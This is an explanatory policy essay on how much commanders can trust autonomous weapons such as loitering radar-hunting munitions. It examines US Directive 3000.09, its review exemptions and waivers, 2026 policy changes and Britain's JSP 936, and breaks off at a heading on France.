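# Commander confidence in autonomous weapons and the rules of engagement

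## What does it mean for a commander to be confident in an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies have used such weapons against incoming missiles since the early 1980s, and newer ones search for targets on land. Anyone who orders their use leaves the final choice of target to the weapon, and needs a reason to expect the result they intended. Official texts often call this expectation "confidence" without specifying who holds it. It might be the institution that tested the weapon, or the commander, meaning the person who authorises or directs its use and is accountable for it.

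In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander wants the enemy's air defences out of action before a dawn attack. At two in the morning, her unit launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor finds a target and then dives into it. She has restricted it to one model of air-defence radar within an area of twenty kilometres by thirty. If it has found nothing by four o'clock, it must dive into empty ground. She does not know how many of these radars are in the area, which one the munition will hit, exactly when it will hit, or what will be next to the radar.

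The Israeli-made Harpy is one such weapon. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study of what attackers must verify, uses it as a model. After launch into a set area, Harpy searches for transmitting radars, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks any match without further human confirmation.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

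Most of the debate starts from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system in substance as above. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend on the operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is.

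An older weapon can be more autonomous than a newer one. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has been in service since 1980, and it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. When a sailor is watching and can halt it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A far more modern missile can be semi-autonomous. If a commander already knows of one radar on a particular hill and has an aircraft fire a HARM at it, an American missile that homes on radar emissions, a human has selected the target and the missile only refines its point of impact.

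The same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it. Sari notes that if the crew widens the release settings so that the seeker may target any radar of a given class within a search area, the missile becomes more like Harpy. The Department of Defense counts some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the selected target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a second radar starts transmitting nearby at that moment, that likelihood drops, but the missile is still classed as semi-autonomous.

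The commander in the radar case chose a model of radar, which is a description of a target. Under the US definitions, she has not selected the target itself. A specific target group means something like a particular formation of tanks, and a model of tank does not qualify. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the governmental expert group that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention, similarly says that a system can still count as autonomous if a human sets the parameters of the target. The munition in the radar case is therefore an autonomous weapon.

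States and scholars dispute these definitions, and President Trump ordered an update of the US directive in June 2026. Britain argued at the UN in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets but does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) contrasts a "standard" view, close to the American one, with "demanding" views that also require, for example, a grasp of higher-level intent (once the British defence ministry's test) or an ability to alter internal rules of operation. The standard view covers decades-old missiles and even landmines, although the US directive excludes mines. A demanding view can be so narrow that hardly anything qualifies. Lundgren and Wood also object that if a definition requires learning during use, the weapons that meet it almost certainly could not pass the testing required for lawful fielding, so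 the definition would settle whether anyone can trust an autonomous weapon before one is examined.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would instead treat the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. The UN expert group agreed on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons in 2026, but Turkey stated for the record at the UN that it reads the wording as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. In November, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

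### What the commander intends

An engagement has its intended effects when the weapon hits the right kind of object within the time and area the commander intended, and causes no more harm to others than she was prepared to accept. The Department of Defense calls the opposite an unintended engagement, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

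This is fairly simple to apply to a preselected target. The radar case is harder because the commander's intention is general. She chose a description rather than a particular radar, and she meant to hit any radar that fits it. The munition has only an antenna and a library of signals, so it attacks whatever emits a matching signal. Usually the description and the signal pick out the same objects, but they may not if the enemy sets out a decoy transmitter, a neutral neighbour runs the same model of radar just over the border, or her own side has captured one and switched it on. The seeker could then work exactly as designed and still produce an engagement she did not intend. The US definition of "failure" allows for this by listing decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes, along with malfunctions and coding errors.

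Harm to others is harder to judge in advance than for a strike on a known site, where planners can look at what surrounds the target. Here the commander has to accept the harm a strike could cause anywhere a radar might plausibly stand within six hundred square kilometres, and a rectangle that is mostly farmland may still contain one village. She can shrink the rectangle to leave the village out, but the weapon would then miss a radar parked there.

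A weapon can also fail without hitting the wrong target. If the munition circles for two hours and dives into a field, it has caused no unintended engagement, but the enemy's radars are still transmitting at dawn. The Department of Defense says explicitly that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A commander's confidence therefore has to cover both the chance that the weapon will do the job and the chance that it will do something else.

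### Assurance, confidence and certainty

Assurance is an institution's judgement, based on tests and reviews, that a weapon is fit for stated uses. Officials make this judgement months or years before any given mission, and it covers all the uses they approve. A commander's confidence is her own belief that the weapon will produce the intended effects in a specific area, at a specific time, against a specific enemy. The US directive calls for testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but doesn't specify who should have it.

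How confident a commander should be in the munition's next match depends on the area as well as on the test results, as some invented figures show. Suppose tests found that the munition's seeker correctly matches the right model of radar in 95 encounters out of 100, and wrongly matches some other transmitter in 1 out of 100. Suppose also that these rates hold in the field and that the munition passes over every transmitter in its area once. In a rectangle with four enemy radars and four other transmitters, the commander can expect 3.8 correct matches and 0.04 wrong ones, so about 99 matches in 100 will be right. Along a coast with one enemy radar and forty ships' radars, the expected numbers are 0.95 and 0.40, and only about 70 in 100 will be right. The test results are the same in both places, but the commander is entitled to much less confidence in a match along the coast because of what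 she knows about the area, which the testers did not know.

A commander can doubt a weapon that has full assurance. On the afternoon before the launch, a reconnaissance drone photographs two trucks near a clinic, each carrying a transmitter that copies the radar's signal. The munition is still approved, its test record is good, and the mission falls within the approved uses. But the commander thinks the munition will quite likely dive on one of the trucks, so she holds it back. Her doubt is consistent with the institution's conclusions, because nobody tested the weapon against those trucks beside that clinic.

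The reverse also happens, when a commander has confidence without assurance. Suppose a second commander has sent the same munition over open desert forty times and seen forty radars destroyed. He now wants to use it over a port, an environment for which no one has tested or approved it. He has no doubts, but his experience comes from places with few other transmitters, so he can infer little from it about a harbour full of them. He is probably more confident than his evidence supports.

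The Department of Defense requires both. Its senior commanders must use these weapons only as they were designed, tested and approved to be used, which rules out the port. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates them must also do so with appropriate care, and a test certificate does not fulfil that duty. The Congressional Research Service describes the human judgement that US policy requires as a broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so appropriate care does not mean steering it by hand.

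Neither assurance nor confidence amounts to certainty. The US standard is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which implies that some will occur. A single good or bad result is weak evidence of whether a commander's confidence was reasonable, because a munition can hit the wrong target even when her confidence was well justified, and a reckless commander can be lucky.

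### Four limits on one attack

An attack by an autonomous weapon has to stay inside four limits together. Different people set them, for different reasons:

- The law of war, the international law on the conduct of hostilities, applies whatever anyone orders. It confines attacks to military objectives and forbids those whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain.
- The domain of use is the set of targets, environments and conditions for which the weapon was designed, tested and approved. Assurance reaches to its edge and no further.
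- Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority stating when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. They can forbid a lawful attack for political reasons, and staff may have to turn them into settings in the weapon before launch.
- Mission limits are the narrower bounds on target, area and time that the commander sets for one mission, such as the rectangle and the four o'clock cut-off.

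An attack can satisfy any three of these and break the remaining one. Suppose first that the enemy crew has moved its radar into the courtyard of an apartment block where families are asleep. The munition's approval covers built-up areas, the rules of engagement list this model of radar and set no minimum distance from housing, and the courtyard lies inside the rectangle. The radar itself is as safe a legal target as there is. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts military radars among objects that are military by nature. The ICRC sees a significantly lower risk of striking a protected object with these than with, for example, a bus that carried soldiers for a while and has gone back to civilian use. But the law also protects the people around the target, and if the expected deaths in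 the apartments are excessive for the gain of one radar, the attack is unlawful. (Forces normally have orders to obey the law as well, so in practice it would breach those too.)

In another case, the radar is in an open field, but freezing fog has come in, and the testers never flew the munition with ice on its wings. The munition finds the radar and destroys it without harming anyone else. The strike may well be lawful, and it is what the commander wanted. But it fell outside the domain of use, and she had no test results to support expecting it to succeed.

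A strike can break the rules of engagement even when the weapon works correctly. Suppose headquarters forbids strikes within ten kilometres of a neutral country's border, for fear of drawing that country into the war, but a staff officer draws the weapon's rectangular operating area from an earlier order, which set the distance at five. The munition then hits an enemy radar seven kilometres from the border. The strike falls inside the area the commander set, takes place in conditions for which the weapon is approved, and complies with the law of war, but it violates headquarters' current order.

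In the last version, the munition breaches a mission limit. The commander set its cut-off for four o'clock, but the cut-off fails and the munition strikes a radar at ten past four. The law, the approval and the rules of engagement would have permitted the same strike at any hour of the night. The commander chose four o'clock because her scouts were to seize the site after that and capture the radar intact.

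Since all four limits have to hold at once, small doubts about each add up. A commander who is 95 per cent sure that each limit holds can be about 81 per cent sure of the whole attack if the four risks are independent, and 80 per cent sure if no two limits ever fail together. She also knows some limits better than others. She set the mission limits herself, but she relies on other people's reports for the state of the weapon's testing, the current wording of the rules of engagement and much of what she knows about civilians in the area.

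## What does United States policy require?

A commander learns much of what she knows about an autonomous weapon from the people who tested and approved it. For American forces, Directive 3000.09 sets out what those people must do before she gets the weapon. The Department of Defense issued the current version in January 2023 to replace one from November 2012. It is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without asking Congress. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use, but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon.

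That last exclusion matters more as AI takes over work done before a weapon fires. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) says it is unclear where the directive's categories would place AI agents that combine intelligence and propose courses of action to commanders. If a program that recommends targets is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not require anyone to show that the program's recommendations are reliable.

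### Who is supposed to be confident?

The main clause calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and training, doctrine and tactics suited to the weapon. In the words of the Department of Defense, these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" in three things:

- The weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures.
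- It completes engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it breaks off or gets further input from the operator.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

For the radar-hunting munition described earlier, the first item covers decoy transmitters, the second covers the rectangle and the four o'clock cut-off, and the third covers faults such as a software error that makes the munition misread a signal.

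The clause does not specify who must have this confidence or set a numerical standard for it. Such a standard would need to state at least how often the weapon may fail and how sure testers must be that the true rate is no higher. These figures may exist elsewhere, because the directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive also ties the standard of testing to the harm an unintended engagement could do, so a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea could pass on weaker evidence than a munition that searches for targets near villages.

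The phrase "sufficient confidence" occurs six times in the directive, and the five uses outside the main clause suggest whose confidence the drafters meant. One concerns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who evaluates whether weapons have met testing standards that provide sufficient confidence. The other four concern officials who watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. All five describe institutional work, so the main clause is most naturally read as being about assurance. But the clause also lists training and doctrine among the sources of confidence, and these are aimed at the people who use the weapon. One could argue that the department also wants commanders to be confident, and the text doesn't rule that out.

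A separate clause requires individuals to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. It covers what a person does and doesn't mention what she believes. The commander in the radar case might read the test summary, check the area for other transmitters, shrink the rectangle, and still put the chance of a good strike at only 70 per cent. If a miss would land harmlessly in a field, launching could still show appropriate care. A commander who feels certain and checks nothing breaks the clause even if his munition hits the right radar.

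The directive comes closest to regulating a commander's beliefs in its rules on training and doctrine. The military services must review both periodically so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it. The services must also certify that operators have had the right training, though the directive mentions no such certification for commanders. None of these rules makes a commander personally responsible for being confident in a weapon before using it. Joint, Army, Navy or Marine Corps doctrine could add such a duty, but the directive does not require the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the services to write one.

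### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later became a vice president of CNAS, a Washington think tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) annotated the new version and marked the main changes. He noted that the 2012 version required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" particular results, while the new version requires them to provide sufficient confidence in those results. He called this "a softer requirement".

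The change affects what counts as a breach. Under the old wording, if a weapon attacked the wrong target, a critic could argue that the tests had failed to ensure that it would function as anticipated. Under the new wording, the same accident is compatible with full compliance if officials had good enough evidence beforehand to expect the weapon to function as anticipated.

But no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will behave as intended against an enemy who tries something new. Taken literally, the 2012 clause required a guarantee that nobody could give, so officials who fielded weapons under it must have accepted something less. The 2023 wording may simply describe their practice more accurately.

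The current directive also keeps the stricter verb in its section on testing, which still opens by giving its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and are robust enough to minimise failures. That passage does not mention time or area, so only the softer wording covers those limits. It's hard to see how the same tests could have to guarantee a result in one section and only support an expectation of it in another. Either the drafters overlooked the older phrase, or they saw little practical difference between the two wordings.

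Other changes made the directive stricter. The 2012 version required limits on the duration of engagements, as Scharre notes, and the 2023 version adds limits on area. It also requires a new review for substantially modified weapons and calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre is right about the clause, but these changes make it hard to conclude that the directive as a whole became more permissive.

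### Why the aim is acceptable risk

The Department of Defense interprets "minimize" in the confidence clause using the standard of acceptable risk described earlier, which a weapon must reach while still meeting the mission's objectives. If the word had its ordinary meaning, only a weapon that never fires would satisfy the clause, because any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target.

The earlier invented test figures, 95 correct matches in 100 and 1 wrong match in 100, show what is at stake. Suppose engineers can make the munition's seeker stricter, so that it wrongly matches only 1 in 1,000 other transmitters, but then it recognises only 60 in 100 radars of the right model. The commander has four enemy radars and four other transmitters in her rectangle, and enough munitions to attack every match:

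| Seeker setting | Expected wrong matches | Expected enemy radars missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Stricter | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| Munitions stay on the ground | 0 | 4 |

The stricter setting cuts the expected number of wrong matches by a factor of ten, but it leaves one or two radars working when the dawn attack begins, and aircrews may die as a result. The commander may well accept that risk to aircrews if the nearest other transmitter is on a hospital roof, but she probably won't if all the others are on remote hilltops with nobody nearby. Under a rule that required the lowest possible risk, she would have to choose the bottom row every time.

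The standard leaves open what level is acceptable and who decides. The answer depends partly on the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, which change from one operation to the next. Testers can report how often the weapon went wrong and under what conditions. But they can't determine whether that record is good enough for a later operation, because they don't know in advance exactly what its commander will be allowed or willing to risk.

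### No human in the loop

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although many people believe that US policy requires this, meaning that a person must approve each attack. The directive also sets up a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so it does not ban them.

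In the radar case, the commander exercises judgement when she chooses the radar model, draws the rectangle, sets the cut-off and decides whether to launch. Whether that is an appropriate level of judgement depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the standard is deliberately vague because the appropriate level changes with the environment.

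The mistake is understandable. The directive exempts weapons from senior review if they attack only what an operator has selected, so a developer can avoid a good deal of bureaucracy by keeping a person in the loop. Forces may also keep tighter control than the technology requires. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can fly an entire mission by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The commentary also infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but acknowledges that the Pentagon has never directly said so. Even if that is correct, officials could approve such a weapon without changing the policy.

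The directive requires some means of stopping a weapon, at least where AI is involved. It incorporates one of the department's ethical principles, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This is a much weaker requirement than approval of every attack, since an operator might watch a hundred engagements and stop only one.

A commander may also want more human judgement when she can tolerate fewer errors. A ship's captain with missiles seconds away may let an automatic gun operate without intervening, and accept that it will sometimes fire at debris. In a busy harbour, the same captain would tolerate far fewer mistakes and want a sailor to confirm each target.

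However, a commander's tolerance, meaning how often she will accept the weapon going wrong, differs from her confidence, which depends on how often she expects it to go wrong. A desperate commander may use a weapon she hardly trusts because losing the battle would be worse. If leaders set the level of human judgement by their tolerance alone, a reckless leader could justify very little human judgement.

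### The two senior approvals

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first decision and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

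Formal development begins once a programme has an initial design and most of the early technical risk is behind it. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, and it includes prototypes that go to units in the field but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Department of Defense lists what the officials must verify at each stage:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
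|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow for it, and for use with appropriate care |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within limits that match the users' intentions | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate item |
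| Failures | The design minimises them | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Commanders and operators use adequate training and doctrine, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
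| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Officials at the first stage judge a design and a set of plans, while those at the second should have results. The first review covers the weapon's time and area limits and its protection of bystanders. The directive does not separately require the second group to confirm that the finished weapon stays within those limits or protects bystanders as well as its designers intended. The tests should reveal problems with either, since they must assess performance in light of what an unintended engagement could do. Still, officials could approve a weapon at the second stage without directly addressing either question.

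The requirement for quick reprogramming lets engineers correct bad behaviour discovered after fielding. It also means that the munition a commander launches in March may run different software from the one she saw perform well in January. The directive requires further testing after such changes.

Neither review can approve a particular mission. Before fielding, the officials consider the rules of engagement that apply or that they can reasonably expect to apply. They might foresee a ban on strikes near a neutral border, but not that headquarters would widen the banned zone from five kilometres to ten on the afternoon of the launch. Their approval gives assurance for a range of uses, and the commander has to work out whether the mission falls within that range.

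### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review, according to how it intends to use them:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles and vessels, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets.
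3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with only materiel as targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a device that jams electronics.

The Phalanx shipboard gun fits the second category when it defends its own crewed ship and a sailor supervises it. The radar-hunting munition fits none of the categories and would need both approvals.

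The 2023 revision widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Scharre explains that the old text exempted a supervised weapon only if people were in the same place as the weapon, so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. They can now supervise it over a network. The third category is new and has no condition about sudden or massed attacks. An uncrewed ship can therefore carry a supervised autonomous gun for its own defence without senior approval. If the gun malfunctions and the network goes down, there may be nobody on board to switch it off.

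An exempt weapon still has to meet the rest of the directive, including the confidence clause, the duty of care and legal review. Under the 2023 version, acquisition officials must also require documentation of each decision that a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares this to adding a checkbox to a process that didn't have one.

The exemptions depend on intended use, so a unit can lose an exemption by using a weapon differently. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a specialised field, must not let their forces use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. For example, a HARM missile aimed at one known radar is exempt, but a crew that widens the missile's settings to cover any radar of a certain class needs specific approval.

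Other cases are less clear. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. The attack begins as semi-autonomous because an operator selected that specific formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they may still be pursuing the original group, or they may be selecting new targets from a general description. The directive does not settle which they are doing, and whether the brigade needed senior approval depends on this. The distinction also affects what the commander can be confident about, because she knew something about the formation but may know nothing about a lone tank beside a farmhouse.

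Even where the senior review applies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any of the four officials who take part in the reviews. The waiver can cover both approvals and everything the officials would have verified. The directive does not define urgency, put a time limit on the waiver or require anyone to publish it.

A waiver leaves the obligations in other parts of the directive in place. The services must still test the weapon and conduct a legal review, and the commander must still use it with appropriate care. But no senior official has to confirm that the tests were good enough. The brigade commander should want to know whether a munition she receives was fielded under a waiver, because she may be relying on test results that no senior official has examined.

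### The position in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, an order on the use of AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review of the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published an update by early December, which leaves the January 2023 version as the latest public text.

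The order gives little detail about what the update should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and its paragraph on the directive does not mention confidence, testing or human judgement. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the goal as fielding systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The current confidence clause would serve that goal fairly well.

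Other parts of the order suggest that bigger changes are possible. The order revokes some restrictions from the Biden administration, which issued the 2023 directive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. It also notes that the order tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had clashed in February over uses of Anthropic's model Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. The phrase about the chain of command may therefore be aimed at suppliers as much as at the behaviour of weapons.

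On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write into law the directive's review process and its requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. The department could then no longer drop either by rewriting the directive.

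The draft would also require weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement, to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. This would still not put a human in the loop, because the supervisor could stop an attack but would not have to approve it. However, it goes further than the 2023 directive, which allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch. A munition with no radio link after launch might have difficulty meeting these requirements.

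The draft also calls for a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help future commanders more than most of the other provisions, because they could learn how a weapon had behaved outside its tests. The chief weapons tester's office would have to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, a return to the older and stricter verb. The administration had meanwhile proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

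Another phrase in the draft, "ultimate human responsibility", overlaps with a proposal from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that he had added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's version would require weapons to enable commanders and operators to exercise that responsibility. This version makes clear that a human is responsible for the use of force, but like the directive, it does not require the commander to believe that the weapon will work.

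It is unclear whether these provisions survived. A later text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its titles on procurement and on research and testing include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed ships, but no section heading in either title refers to human judgement or the review of autonomous weapons. The Senate language could still appear under a different title.

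The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). According to press reports, it would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

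The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo, dated 30 November and obtained by Vincent, that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The Senate committee's draft had separately recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

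Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which could affect how much a commander can rely on official assurance. Under the 2023 directive, for the most part, the services develop and test weapons and train people to use them, and combatant commands employ them. A command that did both would be judging weapons that its own forces were waiting to use. This could help, because problems in the field would reach the developers quickly, but it could also put pressure on testers, especially because the command's approved mission, as Vincent reports it, emphasises building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers. US Special Operations Command is a precedent, since the directive already lists it alongside the services as a developer and tester. The directive has no such entry for the new command, so until an update adds one, the new command would have the same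 duties as any other combatant command.

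## What do Britain, France and other states require?

The American directive does not specify whose confidence a weapon needs. Britain is more specific and has the people who own the risk judge the evidence. France starts by asking which kinds of weapon it should refuse to use at all.

Britain's rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They apply to almost all military AI, from personnel software to weapons, and cover a system from the first idea until it leaves service.

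### Confidence in proportion to reliance

The central idea in JSP 936 is dependability, meaning how far a user can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. The UK Ministry of Defence says confidence in a system "must be commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", but offers no scale for measuring dependability.

Suppose a British brigade launches the radar-hunting munition before an attack. A munition that finds nothing does little harm if the aircraft that follow carry their own anti-radar missiles. Without those missiles, the aircrews' lives depend on the munition, so the brigade needs much stronger evidence that it finds radars. The brigade also relies more heavily on the seeker over a town than over empty desert. Test results that are good enough for one mission may therefore be too weak for another.

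The ministry suggests a partial yardstick. Where AI replaces older technology or human judgement, officials may be able to argue that it is no riskier than what it replaces. They might compare the munition with aircrews who hunt for radars themselves. This is easier to apply than an absolute standard if someone has recorded how often the aircrews made mistakes, but it sets a low bar if they made many. The ministry also accepts individual wrong outputs from some systems if the overall outcome is acceptable. That suits software that plans truck routes better than it suits a weapon, because one wrong output from a weapon could be a strike on a clinic.

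Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and keep judging it throughout the system's life. JSP 936 does not say whether a commander in the field is a risk owner. A commander might own the risk of a particular mission while an official in London owns the risk of having the munition in service. In either case, a risk owner who feels sure on the basis of limited test results has not met the requirement, which concerns the evidence. The ministry comes closest to addressing a commander's own confidence when it says training should help users, including those who decide whether to employ a system, to "calibrate their trust" in it under different conditions.

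### What to do when the evidence is weak

The ministry recognises that a fast-moving operation can involve considerable uncertainty. Risk owners must then understand the uncertainty and communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. They do not have to wait for better evidence or call off the mission. For example, if the latest report on shipping along a coast is a day old, the commander may still launch, but the risk owner must make sure she and her operators know how the report's age affects the chance of a wrong match.

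A stricter duty to hold back whenever evidence is weak would leave a ship's captain unable to defend against a new type of missile. The rule of proportion still applies. If uncertainty lowers the confidence that anyone can have in the munition, the consistent response is to rely on it less, for example by shrinking the search area or having a person confirm each target. JSP 936 similarly requires measures that bound what a system can do, such as limits on area, time or function, partly to make the risks easier to quantify.

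Officials also must not adopt AI that is so hard to assure that it creates too much risk. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, they must halt development or deployment until they can manage the risk. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

### Human involvement as part of the context

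The UK Ministry of Defence defines the context of use as including the mission or task, the environment, the system's constraints and human involvement. Human involvement links the rule on confidence to Britain's policy on human control, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". The amount and kind of involvement can vary as long as people keep meaningful control. For every agreed context, officials must set out where people exercise that control and who is ultimately accountable, and they must review both if the context changes.

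Evidence gathered with one level of human involvement may therefore not support use with another. Suppose testers flew a version of the munition that sends pictures back to an operator. The seeker wrongly matched 4 of every 100 other transmitters, but the operator spotted three of the errors and called off those attacks, leaving 1 wrong attack in 100. If the enemy jams the link during a real mission, the rate rises to 4 in 100, even though the seeker performs as well as it did in the test. A commander who relied on the test report would underestimate the danger by a factor of four.

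The ministry calls the domain of use the "Operational Design Domain". Testers must try the AI across all of it, including realistic cases at its edges, and units must monitor their surroundings to make sure they are still inside it. The ministry warns that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even inside the domain. Testers must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it meets inputs from outside the domain. For the munition that flew into freezing fog, the British rules would therefore require test evidence of its behaviour in conditions beyond those for which it was approved.

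Britain does not publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. In the ministry's view, compliance depends on how a system does something, and a team can usually redesign a doubtful concept until it complies. The ethical risk that remains after safeguards determines who must approve a system. Systems with the two highest risk ratings go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI with kinetic effects gets special attention, but its rating still determines who approves it. In the United States the radar-hunting munition would need senior approval because of the type of weapon it is, whereas in Britain a favourable risk assessment could allow approval at a lower level.

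### How far Britain has put the rules into practice

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement. However, the cover note says the document is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A British weapon in service may therefore not meet all the requirements.

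The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published in October, describes implementation as being at "a formative stage". Seventeen defence organisations, including the three armed services, had each nominated a senior officer to oversee the responsible use of AI. These officers set up governance and submit annual statements, but they do not test or certify systems. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Turning the general policy into guidance for specific uses was still under way.

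The biggest problem the officers reported was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This is a serious weakness because the scheme has no numerical standard and relies on people to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity, but it based this on the organisations' own statements and did not name any weapon that had met or failed the requirements. The public edition of JSP 936 also replaces many references to other rules with "extant internal policy", so outsiders cannot trace how the whole system would apply to a particular weapon.

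### The weapons France renounces

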